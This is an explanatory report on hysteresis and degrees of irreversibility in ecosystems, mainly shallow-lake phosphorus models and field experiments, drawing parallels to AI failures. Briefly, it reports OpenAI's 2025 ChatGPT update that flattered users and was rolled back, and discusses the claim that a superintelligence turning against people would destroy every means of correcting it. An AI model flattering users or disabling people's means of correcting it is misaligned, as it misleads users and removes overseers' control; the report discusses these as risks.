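# Hysteresis and degrees of irreversibility in ecosystems and in AI failures

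## Degrees of irreversibility and the claim of a single try

Ecologists, and the economists and lawyers who write about environmental harm, have found that irreversibility comes in degrees. Some damaged ecosystems recover as soon as the pressure on them stops, others recover slowly, others recover only if the pressure falls far below the level that did the damage, and some never recover. A newer question is whether failures of artificial intelligence vary in the same way. The answer bears on the claim that people will get only one attempt at building a superintelligent machine safely.

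Failures vary in how hard they are to reverse. Lake Veluwe, a shallow lake in the Netherlands, turned murky as phosphorus ran into it and algae multiplied, and it cleared only after decades of effort. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users to an absurd degree, and within days it began putting the previous version back. People noticed both problems and wanted to fix them, but only OpenAI had a saved copy of the earlier state to restore.

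### A vocabulary for damage and recovery

The terms for describing such cases come mostly from ecology. The state of a system is the condition that somebody has chosen to track, such as the clarity of a lake or how often an AI model misbehaves. Suding and Hobbs, in *Threshold models in restoration and conservation*, describe a rangeland by its amounts of grass, shrub and livestock, so its state is a point in three-dimensional space and any change is a movement through that space. The choice of what to track matters because a rangeland could regain all its grass and still lack a wildflower that nobody had counted. A driver is an outside pressure that changes the state, such as the phosphorus entering a lake.

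A system can respond gradually to its driver, so that a little more pressure does a little more damage and easing off reverses it along the same path. Other systems barely change until the driver reaches a threshold, where a small further push causes a large and sudden change. A sudden collapse can still be easy to undo. Suding and Hobbs describe systems that recover as abruptly as they collapsed once the driver drops back below the threshold. Collapse is harder to reverse in systems with alternative stable states, meaning two or more conditions that can each persist at the same level of the driver. These systems show hysteresis, which means that the threshold for recovery is lower than the threshold for collapse, so easing the driver back to the level that caused the damage does not reverse it.

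A motorway queue shows hysteresis. Suppose one lane can carry 2,000 cars an hour at full speed. When slightly more than that arrive, somebody brakes, the cars behind brake harder, and a queue forms. Drivers at the front take a moment to pull away, so only 1,800 cars an hour get out. Cutting arrivals back to 2,000, which the road carried without trouble that morning, is no longer enough, because the queue keeps growing until arrivals fall below 1,800. Between 1,800 and 2,000 cars an hour, the lane can be either flowing or jammed, depending on what happened earlier. The hysteresis comes from a feedback, a process in which a change causes more of the same change. The queue slows the cars leaving it, and the slow departures keep the queue going.

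Slow recovery differs from hysteresis but is easily confused with it. A forest that loggers clear in a season might take eighty years to grow back, but the loggers need only stay away. After twenty years, that forest and a lake with hysteresis would look alike, because in both the pressure has gone and the old state has not returned. Telling them apart requires either waiting longer or cutting the driver further. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) quotes two papers on this difficulty. Kim and colleagues (2022), writing about the climate, point out that a system still away from its initial state when the driver is back at its old level may yet return, given enough time. Rosier and colleagues (2021) hold that, without prior knowledge of a system, the only way to tell whether it has passed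 a tipping point is generally to reverse the driver and look for hysteresis.

Here, a change is irreversible if no available reduction of the driver restores the earlier state. What is available depends on the time span and the means at hand, so a claim of irreversibility means little unless it includes both.

It is hard to establish how many real ecosystems show hysteresis. Suding and Hobbs note that the theory requires evidence that a system stays stable for longer than the life of any one organism in it, which in a forest means decades or more. Few managers can wait that long. They add that most managers who apply threshold models do not rigorously test the underlying assumptions, and that the models fit some systems better than others.

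### Senses of "irreversible"

Environmental scientists often use the word "irreversible" but seldom define it. Buhr and colleagues screened the full text of 996 articles and found 91 in which reversibility or irreversibility played a substantive part. Of these, 74.7 per cent gave no definition, and 27.5 per cent contained statements that warned against an outcome or signalled urgency, so the word often served as a warning as well as a description.

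The word "irreversible" can make at least three different claims. The strongest is that nobody can bring the earlier state back by any means. Extinction is the standard example, and any death is another. Buhr and colleagues call this the categorical or terminal sense. They note that even in this sense, whether a change counts as irreversible can depend on technology, since some people claim that "de-extinction" techniques could restore lost species.

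A weaker claim is that people could reverse the change but the price is too high. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that a clear line separates this claim from the first. Developed land can often return to its original condition at considerable expense, and even lost forests can come back, but sometimes the cost is prohibitive and sometimes restoration is literally impossible. Perhaps, he writes, "we have a continuum, not a dichotomy", and the question is at what cost a change can be reversed. Irreversibility then depends partly on budgets and public support. When a government declares a wetland beyond saving, it may mean that restoration is impossible or that it has other priorities. Buhr and colleagues warn that the label "irreversible" can reflect a deliberate decision that the effects are "too costly to reverse".

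Another kind of claim is that the earlier state will return, but not in our lifetime. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has defined this kind of irreversibility in two ways. In the glossary of its Fifth Assessment Report, a disturbed state is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the disturbance took. In the Sixth, it is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". Taken literally, the older definition makes the cleared forest irreversible, because eighty years is far longer than a season. Under the newer one, the same forest is irreversible for a firm that plans ten years ahead but reversible for a forester who plans for two centuries. The choice of time scale is partly an ethical one. Two influential studies of climate tipping points, which Buhr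 and colleagues discuss, pair a "political time horizon" of less than a hundred years with an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000. Both of the panel's definitions also cover only recovery through natural processes, so they are a poor fit for AI models, which do not recover if left alone.

Some authors use "irreversible" for what others call hysteresis. In 2014 Timothy Lenton, a leading writer on tipping points, called a change irreversible if recovery takes a larger change in the driver. Rosier and colleagues use the word the same way and keep "permanently irreversible" for changes that cannot be reversed at all. A reader who misses this could think a lake cannot recover when it only needs a deeper cut in phosphorus.

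Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word and asks whether each only describes or also evaluates. The thermodynamic sense is neutral and applies to every real process, so it can't identify the harms that people should worry about. Sunstein makes a similar point about time. If a couple spends July in Greece, they can't get that July back to spend elsewhere, so every act is irreversible under a narrow enough description. The word picks out particular harms only once someone specifies which features of the earlier state they want back. Nor is permanence alone a reason for alarm. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but no one proposes special precautions against it. On this reading, irreversibility makes an already serious harm worse.

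In the economic sense of irreversibility, permanence matters more in its own right. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in a 1974 paper that Sunstein summarises, imagined authorities deciding whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to loggers. Some invented figures illustrate the argument. Logging pays 20 whenever it happens. Preservation is equally likely to be worth 30 or nothing, and everyone will know which in a year. If the authorities must decide today, they should log, because preservation has an expected value of only 15. If they wait, they can preserve the forest if it turns out to be worth 30 and log it for 20 if not, which gives an expected value of 25. The extra 5 is the value of keeping the option open, and it exists only because logging is permanent. If the forest grew back the next year at no cost, the authorities could log at once and still preserve it later.

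Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turned this reasoning into the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle: when a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. But Sunstein concedes that precautions can be irreversible too. Money spent on cutting emissions is gone, and a country that gives up coal may build nuclear plants that carry lasting risks. The choice then depends on the likelihood and size of the losses on each side, which the principle gives no way to estimate.

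This economic conception leaves out what people feel they lose when a species disappears. On Sunstein's account, they feel they have lost something unique and incommensurable with money, meaning that no sum of money is the same kind of thing. He adds that "incommensurable" does not mean infinitely valuable.

### Five measures of a failure

Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, arranges reversibility on a scale from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. He judges a case by how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke them, and whether a substitute exists for what was lost. The rest of this report uses a similar scheme with five measures: how far the driver must fall, recovery time, cost, remaining loss, and whether the means of correction survive. It is a working scheme for comparing lakes with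 AI systems and has no official standing in either field.

Hysteresis adds a measure of how far the driver must fall before recovery begins. On the motorway, arrivals had to drop from 2,000 cars an hour to below 1,800. Recovery time is how long the system then takes to return, and it depends partly on the depth of the cut. With arrivals at 1,700 an hour, a queue of 300 cars shrinks by 100 an hour and lasts three hours; at 1,200, it clears in thirty minutes. Cost is whatever people spend or give up to bring about the recovery, including the journeys of people the police turn away at the slip road. A deeper cut therefore tends to bring faster recovery at a higher cost, so a single figure for "how reversible" would be misleading.

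Remaining loss is what is still missing after the system as a whole has recovered. The road may be clear by six o'clock, but a passenger who missed her flight has still missed it. In a lake, the loss could be a species that died out during the murky years, and in an AI incident it could be private data that leaked before anyone stopped the system. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes such losses, where something can be done but "it is not enough", and adds that outsiders may never know whether it is enough. Remaining loss depends on judgement more than the other measures do. A replanted wood may satisfy someone who wanted timber and shade but not console someone who wanted the old trees.

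The last measure is whether the people, tools and access needed for a repair survive. It determines whether anyone can attempt the repair, while the other four measures describe how hard the repair would be. A breakdown truck, for example, cannot clear a crash if it is stuck in the queue behind it. Suding and Hobbs give an ecological example. Many plant communities regrow from seed in the soil, and an extreme disturbance can destroy that seed. If farms or roads have also cut the habitat off from other sources of native seed, it can permanently lose the ability to recover, even after the disturbance ends. For an AI system, the equivalents would include a stored copy of the earlier model, engineers who can still get at the machines, and staff who remember how to do the work by hand.

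The measures can disagree. A system can return in days but with a permanent loss, or it can take half a century to recover completely at almost no cost.

### One critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, is the best-known source of the claim that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically every mental task, allows only one critical try. A critical try is an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt. Rocket engineers can lose a rocket and build a better one because they survive the failure, but on this view the builders of a superintelligence that turned against people would not. Of the five measures, the claim concerns the last, since it holds that this failure would destroy every means of correcting it. The rival proposal is to ask how recoverable each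 actual or feared failure is, over what time span and by what means, instead of asking whether there is a first try that must succeed. Both sides can agree that human extinction would be irreversible in the strictest sense, but they disagree about whether that outcome should determine which question people ask about all other failures.

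## What lake models say about when damage can be undone

Much of the theory of hysteresis comes from the study of shallow lakes, and its core is a single equation. Depending on the value of one parameter, a polluted lake clears as pollution falls, clears only after a much deeper cut, or stays murky even after pollution stops. The calculations also show how much a judgement that damage is "irreversible" depends on what the modeller holds fixed.

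### Pushing the state and changing the driver

Ecologists suspected that one environment could support several lasting communities before they could describe this mathematically. *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (Paige, Patterson and Hastings, 2026) traces the idea to A. S. Watt, who in 1947 described how patches of vegetation could differ under similar conditions. In 1969 Richard Lewontin proposed treating a community as a point in a space of possible communities, with an arrow at each point showing where the community would move next. A stable state is then a point to which the community returns from anywhere nearby. In 1973 C. S. Holling added the idea of resilience, the size of the disturbance a system can absorb without shifting to a different stable state.

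Evidence came more slowly. In 1974 J. P. Sutherland, who studied the organisms that settle on submerged surfaces, called multiple stable points "an undeniable reality", but he could not replicate his results. In 1983 critics such as Connell and Sousa objected that field workers had not shown that the environments they compared were the same. In *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (2001), Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues described candidates for such shifts in lakes, coral reefs, woodlands, deserts and oceans, but granted that the shifts had seemed easier to demonstrate in models than in the real world.

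Ecologists often picture an ecosystem as a ball on hilly ground. The ball's position is the state of the system. The bottom of each valley is a stable state, and the valley around it is its basin of attraction, the set of positions from which the ball rolls to that bottom. The ball can change valleys in two ways. A shock can push it over a ridge while the ground stays the same, as when a hurricane rips out a lake's plants. The ground can also change, as when rising phosphorus makes a valley shallower until it disappears and the ball rolls into another.

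In practice, gradual change and sudden shocks often combine. Scheffer and colleagues describe Lake Apopka in Florida, where changes in the surrounding farmland had gradually made the lake more vulnerable. In 1947 a hurricane destroyed the lake's plants and probably set off the collapse in water quality. The earlier changes had done little visible harm, but they had reduced the size of the storm that the lake could withstand, so anyone looking only at the year of the collapse would blame the storm alone.

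Recovery can also come from changing either the driver or the state, so a manager who cannot lower the driver far enough may still be able to push the state. Whether an intervention acts on the driver or the state depends partly on the choice of model. A modeller can treat fishing as a driver if the fleet takes its catch regardless of how many fish remain, but fishing becomes part of the state if the fleet shrinks as the fish population falls.

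### The phosphorus equation

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, introduced the lake model that later researchers have used most. Eutrophication is the enrichment of water with nutrients, which feeds algae and turns the water green. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, reduced the model to this form:

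dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the lake's algae, and dx/dt is how fast that amount changes. The first term, a, is the driver, the input of phosphorus from farms and sewage. The second, bx, is the loss of phosphorus as it settles to the bottom, flows out or passes into other organisms, and it doubles when x doubles.

The last term is recycling, the phosphorus that the sediment releases back into the water. It is tiny when x is small, climbs steeply in the middle and then levels off, never exceeding 1. It adds about 0.01 at x = 0.1, 0.2 at x = 0.5, 0.5 at x = 1 and 0.9 at x = 3. This S-shape creates the model's feedback, because over the steep stretch a little more phosphorus in the water makes the sediment release a good deal more.

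Mäler and colleagues rescale all the quantities, measuring phosphorus relative to the level at which recycling reaches half its maximum, and input relative to the maximum recycling rate. The number b therefore measures how readily a lake loses phosphorus relative to how strongly its sediment can recycle it. Scheffer and colleagues use an equation of the same general form for the spread of deserts, with x as bare soil, a as the destruction of plants, b as the rate at which plants recolonise the soil, and the last term as erosion.

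### Three classes of lake

The lake stops changing when dx/dt is zero, which happens when

a = bx − x²/(1 + x²)

The right-hand side is the input needed to hold the lake at phosphorus level x. If it always rises with x, each input corresponds to exactly one phosphorus level, and lowering the input takes the lake back down the same path. If it rises, falls and rises again, some inputs correspond to three levels.

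The slope of this curve, b − 2x/(1 + x²)², determines which of these happens. The second term is the rate at which recycling increases with phosphorus, and it peaks at 3√3/8, about 0.65, when x = 1/√3, about 0.58. If b exceeds 0.65, the slope is positive everywhere and the lake is reversible. If b is lower, the curve folds, and the lake collapses at the top of the fold and recovers at the bottom.

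With b = 0.6 and an input of 0.1, the equation has three steady states, x = 1/3, x = 1/2 and x = 1. At this input, the lake can stay clear at 1/3 or murky at 1 indefinitely. The middle value is the threshold between them. If a storm washes in enough phosphorus to lift x from 0.33 to 0.45, the lake drifts back to 0.33. If the storm lifts x to 0.55, the lake continues to 1, even though the regular input never changed.

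Slowly raising the input from a low level can also make the lake collapse. At b = 0.52, the lake stays fairly clear until the input reaches about 0.074, when x is 0.31. Any further increase sends x up to about 1.44. Returning the input to 0.07 barely lowers x. The lake becomes clear again only when the input falls below about 0.020, 73 per cent below the level at which it collapsed. The cut can be temporary, because once the lake is clear the input can rise again to any level below about 0.074 without causing another collapse.

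Damage becomes irreversible when the recovery point drops to zero. With no input, the lake can stay murky only if recycling alone replaces the phosphorus it loses, which requires b = x/(1 + x²). This fraction is at most 0.5, at x = 1, so a murky lake must clear once its input stops unless b is 0.5 or less. At b = 0.48, the lake collapses at an input of about 0.062 and recovers at about −0.020, a negative input that would mean taking phosphorus out of the lake.

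| b | Class | Input at collapse | Input at recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | reversible | no collapse | no threshold |
| 0.60 | hysteretic | 0.102 | 0.090 |
| 0.52 | hysteretic | 0.074 | 0.020 |
| 0.48 | irreversible by input alone | 0.062 | −0.020 |

Damage to lakes in the last class is irreversible only in the sense that cutting the input alone cannot undo it. At b = 0.48 and zero input, the murky lake settles at x = 1.33, and the ridge lies at x = 0.75. Anything that pushed the phosphorus in the algae below 0.75 while the input stayed at zero would restore the clear lake permanently. Changing b is another route. Mäler and colleagues suggest releasing certain fish to alter the fauna, and Scheffer and colleagues describe whole-lake experiments in which a temporary, drastic reduction of fish returned lakes to a lasting clear state, provided nutrient levels were not too high.

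The change from one class to the next is also gradual. As b falls from 0.65 to 0.5, the cut in input needed to undo the damage rises smoothly from zero to 100 per cent, passing 12 per cent at b = 0.6 and 73 per cent at 0.52. A lake at 0.501 and one at 0.499 belong to different classes, but nobody could tell them apart by measurement, since Mäler and colleagues note that estimates of the parameters vary considerably between lakes. Capon (2015) similarly urged ecologists studying any ecosystem to consider explicitly whether observed changes lie along a continuum instead of between categorically different states.

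More detailed models also have one threshold for collapse and one for recovery, but the two don't always differ. In *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes*, Janse, de Senerpont Domis and colleagues analysed lakes with PCLake, a dynamic model of interacting lake processes, and describe the critical phosphorus input for recovery as "often" lower than the one for collapse.

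### Slow recovery, and slowness as a warning

Carpenter and colleagues described a reversible lake as one that recovers immediately and in proportion to the cut in input. In models like theirs, however, recovery can be proportional but far from immediate.

Let f(x) be the right-hand side of the lake equation, with slope f′(x) = 2x/(1 + x²)² − b. If something shifts x a small distance from a stable equilibrium, that distance shrinks at a rate of |f′(x)| times itself, where the slope is taken at the equilibrium. About 37 per cent of the distance remains after a time of 1/|f′(x)|, which is the recovery time. The same formula applies after a small cut in the driver, because the cut leaves the lake slightly off its new equilibrium.

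A lake with b = 0.7 has no fold and no threshold. At a phosphorus level of x = 0.1, the lake loses 0.7 of each extra unit of phosphorus per unit of time and recycling returns 0.2, so the net loss is 0.5 and recovery takes about 2 time units. At x = 0.58, the lake still loses 0.7 but recycling returns 0.65, so the net loss is only 0.05 and recovery takes about 20 time units. A time unit corresponds to a different number of years in each lake. Beyond x = 0.58 the recycling curve flattens, and by x = 1 the recovery time is back down to 5. Like the cleared forest, this lake recovers slowly, but phosphorus inputs don't have to be cut below their old level.

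Recovery slows much more in a lake with a fold. At the edge of collapse, extra recycling matches extra loss, so f′(x) is zero and the recovery time is infinite. Ecologists call this critical slowing down, and it can be used to detect a threshold before the lake reaches it. This doesn't require disturbing the lake deliberately, because weather does so all the time. When recovery is slow, the effects of one shock remain when the next arrives, so they add up and the lake fluctuates more widely. For small random shocks of constant strength, the variance of x is proportional to the recovery time, so if recovery takes ten times as long, typical swings are about three times as large.

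Several researchers have tried to use this to give advance warning of a shift. According to the survey *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes* (2021), Carpenter and Brock generated artificial data from a lake model, then analysed them with a simpler, wrong model, as a scientist who did not know the true equations might. The standard deviation of phosphorus in the water still rose before the lake shifted. *Indicators of Regime Shifts in Ecological Systems* (Contamin and Ellison, 2009) compared six indicators on the same model. The most useful one separated fast fluctuations from slow ones and tracked the fast ones. The survey also describes work on Erhai Lake in China, where Wang and colleagues developed a way to use sparse data to detect "flickering", rapid jumps between two states before a lasting switch.

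The lake equation shows why such an alarm can mislead. Recovery slowed tenfold in the lake with b = 0.7, which was in no danger of collapse. In the lake with b = 0.52, the recovery time is about 3 at x = 0.1, when the input is about 57 per cent of the level that causes collapse. At x = 0.2, the input has reached 89 per cent of that level, but the recovery time is still under 7. Most of the slowing comes after that, and the recovery time reaches about 67 at x = 0.3. An alarm set for a tenfold slowing would therefore go off in the safe lake, and in the endangered lake it would go off only when it was almost too late. Researchers tested the indicators on artificial lakes that had a threshold to cross, so those tests could show that a rise precedes a shift, but a rise can also occur without one.

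A shock can also make a lake collapse with no gradual approach to detect. In the lake with b = 0.6 and an input of 0.1, a storm that lifts x past 0.5 causes a collapse without any change in the driver. Slow recovery might show that the valley is shallow, but it can't show when the storm will come. Scheffer and colleagues thought early-warning signals were hard to obtain for reasons like this. They advised managers to protect resilience by controlling slow variables that people can monitor, such as land use and nutrient stocks, instead of trying to prevent every disturbance. Twenty-five years later, Paige and colleagues still call the signals promising but under development.

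### Long transients

So far a "stable" state has meant one that lasts forever if nothing disturbs it, which no one can confirm by observation. Paige and colleagues define a transient as behaviour that persists over ecologically relevant timescales but is not where the system finally settles. They argue that it may be impossible to tell long transients from stable states in the field.

A badly chosen clean-up of the lake with b = 0.52 produces such a transient. The lake recovers only if the input falls below 0.0196. Suppose a manager who wants to spend as little as possible cuts the input to 0.0186, 5 per cent below that threshold. The lake starts at x = 1.44 and takes about 190 time units to fall to 0.3. About 130 of those units pass between 1.06 and 0.86, where recovery almost stops because losses exceed input and recycling combined by as little as 0.001. If the manager stopped the input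 altogether, the fall from 1.44 to 0.3 would take about 33 units.

A lake in the middle of the slow stretch will recover without a deeper cut in input, although a deeper cut would help. But anyone who sampled it then would find a low input, murky water and no clear trend, and might well conclude that the manager had not cut far enough or that the lake was past saving. The reversal test that Rosier and colleagues recommend therefore gives the wrong answer here if the observer stops too soon.

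A murky state that is irreversible in the simple lake equation can also turn out to be a long transient. The equation treats the sediment as fixed, but sediment fills with phosphorus during polluted years and empties afterwards. An extended model by Carpenter, described in the survey, tracks the phosphorus in the soil, the water and the sediment separately. Adding its equations for water and sediment cancels out settling and recycling, because they only move phosphorus between the two. This leaves the run-off coming in, minus the outflow and the burial of phosphorus in deep mud. Once the run-off stops, the total can only fall, and it keeps falling until the lake is clear. How long this takes depends on how fast the lake flushes and buries its phosphorus.

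This helps only if people can wait. The same extension implies that prolonged pollution makes recovery harder, because more phosphorus in the sediment raises the maximum rate of recycling and so lowers b. If the sediment store grew by 46 per cent with everything else equal, b would fall from 0.7 to 0.48, and a lake that had been reversible would stay murky even at zero input until that store had emptied. Early action would therefore save time and keep the lake in a class that is easier to restore.

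Random shocks also make it harder to call damage permanent. *Optimal control, viscosity approximation and Arrhenius Law for the shallow lake problem* (2024) adds noise to the lake equation, and the lake then moves from clear to murky and back again. The waiting times follow Arrhenius's law, which chemists use for the speed of reactions. The expected wait grows exponentially with the depth of the valley the lake sits in, relative to the noise. If the valley is deep enough, the lake may stay in one state for longer than any society lasts.

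Field ecologists often compare many sites at one moment instead of watching one site for decades. If patches of land under the same rainfall cluster into forest and savanna with little in between, that suggests two stable states. Paige and colleagues point out that this inference holds only if each patch has had time to settle, and that real differences in the environment can produce the same clusters. Coral reefs, for instance, are unlikely to be in equilibrium. A positive feedback is necessary for alternative stable states but not sufficient, because the lake with b = 0.7 has recycling and yet only one state for each input.

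Paige and colleagues point out that a true transient ends without intervention, while an alternative stable state does not. A manager who mistakes a transient for a stable state may pay for a recovery that would have happened anyway, and one who makes the opposite mistake may wait indefinitely. Since the evidence may not distinguish the two, Paige and colleagues advise working out what an action would do in both cases. Even a transient can justify intervention if it lasts long enough to matter to the people living with it.

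### What the equation takes for granted

The equation assumes that people know the phosphorus input and can set it. In Carpenter's extended model they can set it only indirectly, because soil holds phosphorus from past fertiliser and keeps leaking it into the lake after farmers stop applying more. A ban on fertiliser would therefore lower the input gradually, over years. The parameter b can also drift, because warmer water speeds the release of phosphorus from sediment. A lake could then move into a class that is harder to restore while its managers still used thresholds measured in a cooler decade.

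It also assumes a manager who stands outside the system and chooses the input for the good of the lake. Mäler and colleagues relaxed this assumption by letting two communities share a lake with b = 0.6, each weighing its own farming against clean water. A single planner would choose an input of 0.1, just below the collapse point of 0.1021. When each community acts for itself, the lake can either stay clear at a total input of 0.1012 or be murky at 0.2108. Welfare is much lower for both communities when the lake is murky, but neither gains by cutting back alone. If they later agree to cooperate, they must first cut the input to about 0.09 and wait for the lake to clear before raising it to 0.1. Carpenter, Brock and Hanson (1999), in *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management*, went further and simulated the lake and the society around it as one system. Models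 of lost human skill have to do the same, because the people who would correct the loss are the ones losing the skill.

In the basic equation, the manager can still change *a* no matter how badly the lake collapses. The equation can represent two of the five measures of a failure, how far the driver must fall and how long recovery takes, and Mäler and colleagues add a cost. It has no term for whether the means of correction survive.

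Estimating these thresholds takes repeated observation. Scheffer and colleagues think the strongest cases for alternative stable states combine repeated shifts, studies of the feedbacks, and models that can plausibly explain the field data. Paige and colleagues note that the ideal experiment would hold the environment constant, start the system from different states, and then change the driver in both directions, but that the size of ecosystems, conservation and ethics mostly rule it out. Lakes are unusually well suited to repeated observation because there are many of them and some have collapsed and recovered within a working lifetime. If a system is unique and has never collapsed, nobody could measure b or locate the recovery point in advance, and a single collapse would reveal only the threshold at which it began.

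## Ecosystem experiments and long records of recovery

The lake equation predicts what hysteresis would look like, but a manager has only measurements, some of them decades old and taken for other purposes. Proving hysteresis requires raising the driver until the system shifts, lowering it again, and comparing the two paths. Paige and colleagues consider a sustained change in conditions more informative than a passing shock. A shock may show that a murky state can persist, but not how far phosphorus would have to fall to end it.

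### Why field records rarely settle the matter

Comparing a system's path as the driver rises with its path as the driver falls misleads if the driver moves too fast. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, warn that some hysteresis-like pattern will always appear unless the system responds much faster than the driver changes. Suppose an invented lake has no threshold, and its long-run murkiness simply matches its phosphorus input, both on a scale from 0 to 10. Murkiness approaches its long-run level at a rate of 20 per cent of the remaining difference per year. If the input climbs from 0 to 10 over ten years and falls back over the next ten, murkiness is 1.8 when the input passes 5 on the way up and 6.6 when it passes 5 on the way down, which looks like hysteresis on a graph. If the rise and the fall each take a hundred years, the two figures are 4.5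 and 5.5. As the driver slows, the gap between the two figures shrinks towards nothing in a slow but reversible lake, but it stays open in a lake with alternative stable states unless a shock moves the lake from one state to the other.

In the field, one driver seldom changes slowly while the others stay constant, so a sudden jump in a long record may reflect a sudden change in some condition that nobody measured. In 158 Dutch ditches, the cover of floating plants clustered around two values, which could indicate either two stable states or two kinds of ditch. A threshold without hysteresis could also produce either the jump or the clustering. Scheffer and Carpenter conclude that field data can give good indications of alternative stable states but can never prove them.

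Not every persistent state counts as stable. Some marine animals settle on bare surfaces in huge numbers and keep other species out until they die of old age. Scheffer and Carpenter don't count this as a stable state unless the animals replace themselves.

### Experiments in vessels, ponds and whole lakes

Experimenters can hold conditions equal, which field observers cannot. In one laboratory test, researchers grew waterweed, which lives below the surface, with floating duckweed under identical conditions. They varied only the starting amounts of each plant, and the mixtures developed towards different end states. Gravel pits in England provided a similar but less controlled comparison. Lakes that formed in neighbouring pits became clear or murky depending on how the pits had been excavated, and stayed that way for decades. When managers temporarily reduced the fish in one of the murky pits,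 it became clear and stayed clear for a long time, which makes it less likely that lasting differences in the lake beds from the digging explain the contrast.

An experimenter who isolates a pond to test whether it recovers may keep the original species from coming back, and so cause the failure to recover that the experiment was designed to detect. In *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, Arne Schröder, Lennart Persson and André de Roos (2005) reviewed 35 experiments for problems like this, partly by comparing the length of each experiment with the life span of the organisms in it. They judged 14 unsuitable as tests. Of the other 21, 13 showed alternative stable states and 8 did not. Ecologists tend to run these experiments where they already suspect two states, so the 13 show that such states exist but not how common they are in nature.

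Laboratory experiments have also confirmed that recovery slows before a population collapses. Lei Dai and colleagues (2012), in *Generic indicators for loss of resilience before a tipping point leading to population collapse*, grew yeast on table sugar. Yeast cells break this sugar down at their surface and most of the product drifts to their neighbours, so cells in a dense population are better fed than cells in a sparse one. Each day the researchers diluted the culture by transferring a small part of it into fresh medium. Heavier dilution brought the population closer to collapse, and its fluctuations became larger and lasted longer.

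Annelies Veraart and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, measured directly how recovery slows near a tipping point. They exposed cyanobacteria, the microbes behind many lake blooms, to gradually increasing light. The cells shade one another, so a thick culture can survive light that would kill a thin one. The researchers periodically removed some of the cells and timed the regrowth, which took longer as the culture approached collapse.

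Both teams knew their populations could collapse. The yeast also illustrates an extreme form of irreversibility, because once the last cell dies, diluting the culture less cannot bring it back. It can then be restored only from a sample kept in another flask.

Whole lakes are harder to control, but several have served as experiments. In 1973, researchers in north-western Ontario hung a plastic curtain across Lake 226 and began fertilising both halves with carbon and nitrogen, adding phosphorus to only one. They stopped in 1980. Within a few years the lake's chemistry and mix of algae had returned to their earlier condition, according to *Eutrophication and Warming Drive Algal Community Shifts in Synchronised Time Series*. On those two measures, Lake 226 behaved like a reversible lake. Researchers have fertilised nearby Lake 227 every year since 1969. If they stop, the lake's response could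 test the prediction in Carpenter's extended lake model that prolonged pollution makes recovery harder.

Peter Lake in Michigan has the most closely watched record. It and Paul Lake were two basins of an hourglass-shaped lake until researchers separated them with an earthen dike. According to *Time scale of resilience loss*, Peter Lake covers 2.7 hectares and Paul Lake 1.7, and water flows from Paul into Peter. Paul Lake is a good reference because it has the same weather but receives nothing that researchers add to Peter Lake.

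Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, used Peter and Paul Lakes to test whether warning signs appear before a food web changes. Largemouth bass eat small fish, small fish eat tiny drifting animals, and those animals eat algae, so adding bass can alter every level below them. Peter Lake held 39 adult bass at the start. The researchers added 12 in 2008 and 30 in 2009, and the bass produced about 1,280 young in 2009. By the second half of August 2010, Peter Lake resembled Paul Lake in its numbers of small fish, its mass of drifting animals and its chlorophyll, a green pigment that indicates the amount of algae.

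Floating sensors recorded chlorophyll every five minutes. During much of 2009 and the first half of 2010, chlorophyll fluctuated more widely in Peter Lake than in Paul Lake and recovered more slowly from small disturbances. These signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. The researchers deliberately made detection easy by changing the driver slowly, sampling often and using the untouched Paul Lake for comparison. They warn that the signals may fail if a driver pushes a system across its threshold too fast.

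The bass experiment did not test hysteresis because its design included no attempt at reversal. The researchers called reversibility a key question for future field work. *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, quotes Carpenter as saying that regime shifts "tend to be hard to reverse". He may be right, but this experiment does not provide evidence for that view.

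A later experiment on Peter Lake did include a reversal. On 1 June 2015, researchers began adding nitrogen and 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre every day, having decided in advance which readings would make them stop. According to the University of Virginia, whose Michael Pace led the study, the warnings came more than two weeks before a bloom. After the researchers stopped, the algae soon declined to about the level of the unfertilised lake, while a third lake that they kept fertilising developed a large bloom. This is good evidence that stopping early works, but weak evidence about hysteresis, because the researchers stopped before Peter Lake had settled into a lasting murky state. A lake with alternative stable states would also recover if the nutrient supply were cut before the lake crossed its threshold.

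### Lake Veluwe

Lake Veluwe comes closer to a full reversal. Dutch engineers created the lake in 1957 while reclaiming land. It covers about 3,050 hectares and averages only 1.5 metres deep, so light reaches most of the bottom when the water is clear. In its early years, stoneworts, which are algae that grow like rooted plants, formed meadows on the lake bed. Phosphorus from sewage works and farmland then poured in, and by the early 1970s the stoneworts were gone and cyanobacteria bloomed all year.

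Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007), in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, assembled more than thirty years of data on Lake Veluwe. In 1969 stoneworts still covered a considerable part of the lake, although phosphorus in the water already exceeded 0.20 milligrams per litre in summer. They vanished soon afterwards. When the first ones returned, around 1990, the concentration had fallen below 0.10, less than half the level at which they had disappeared.

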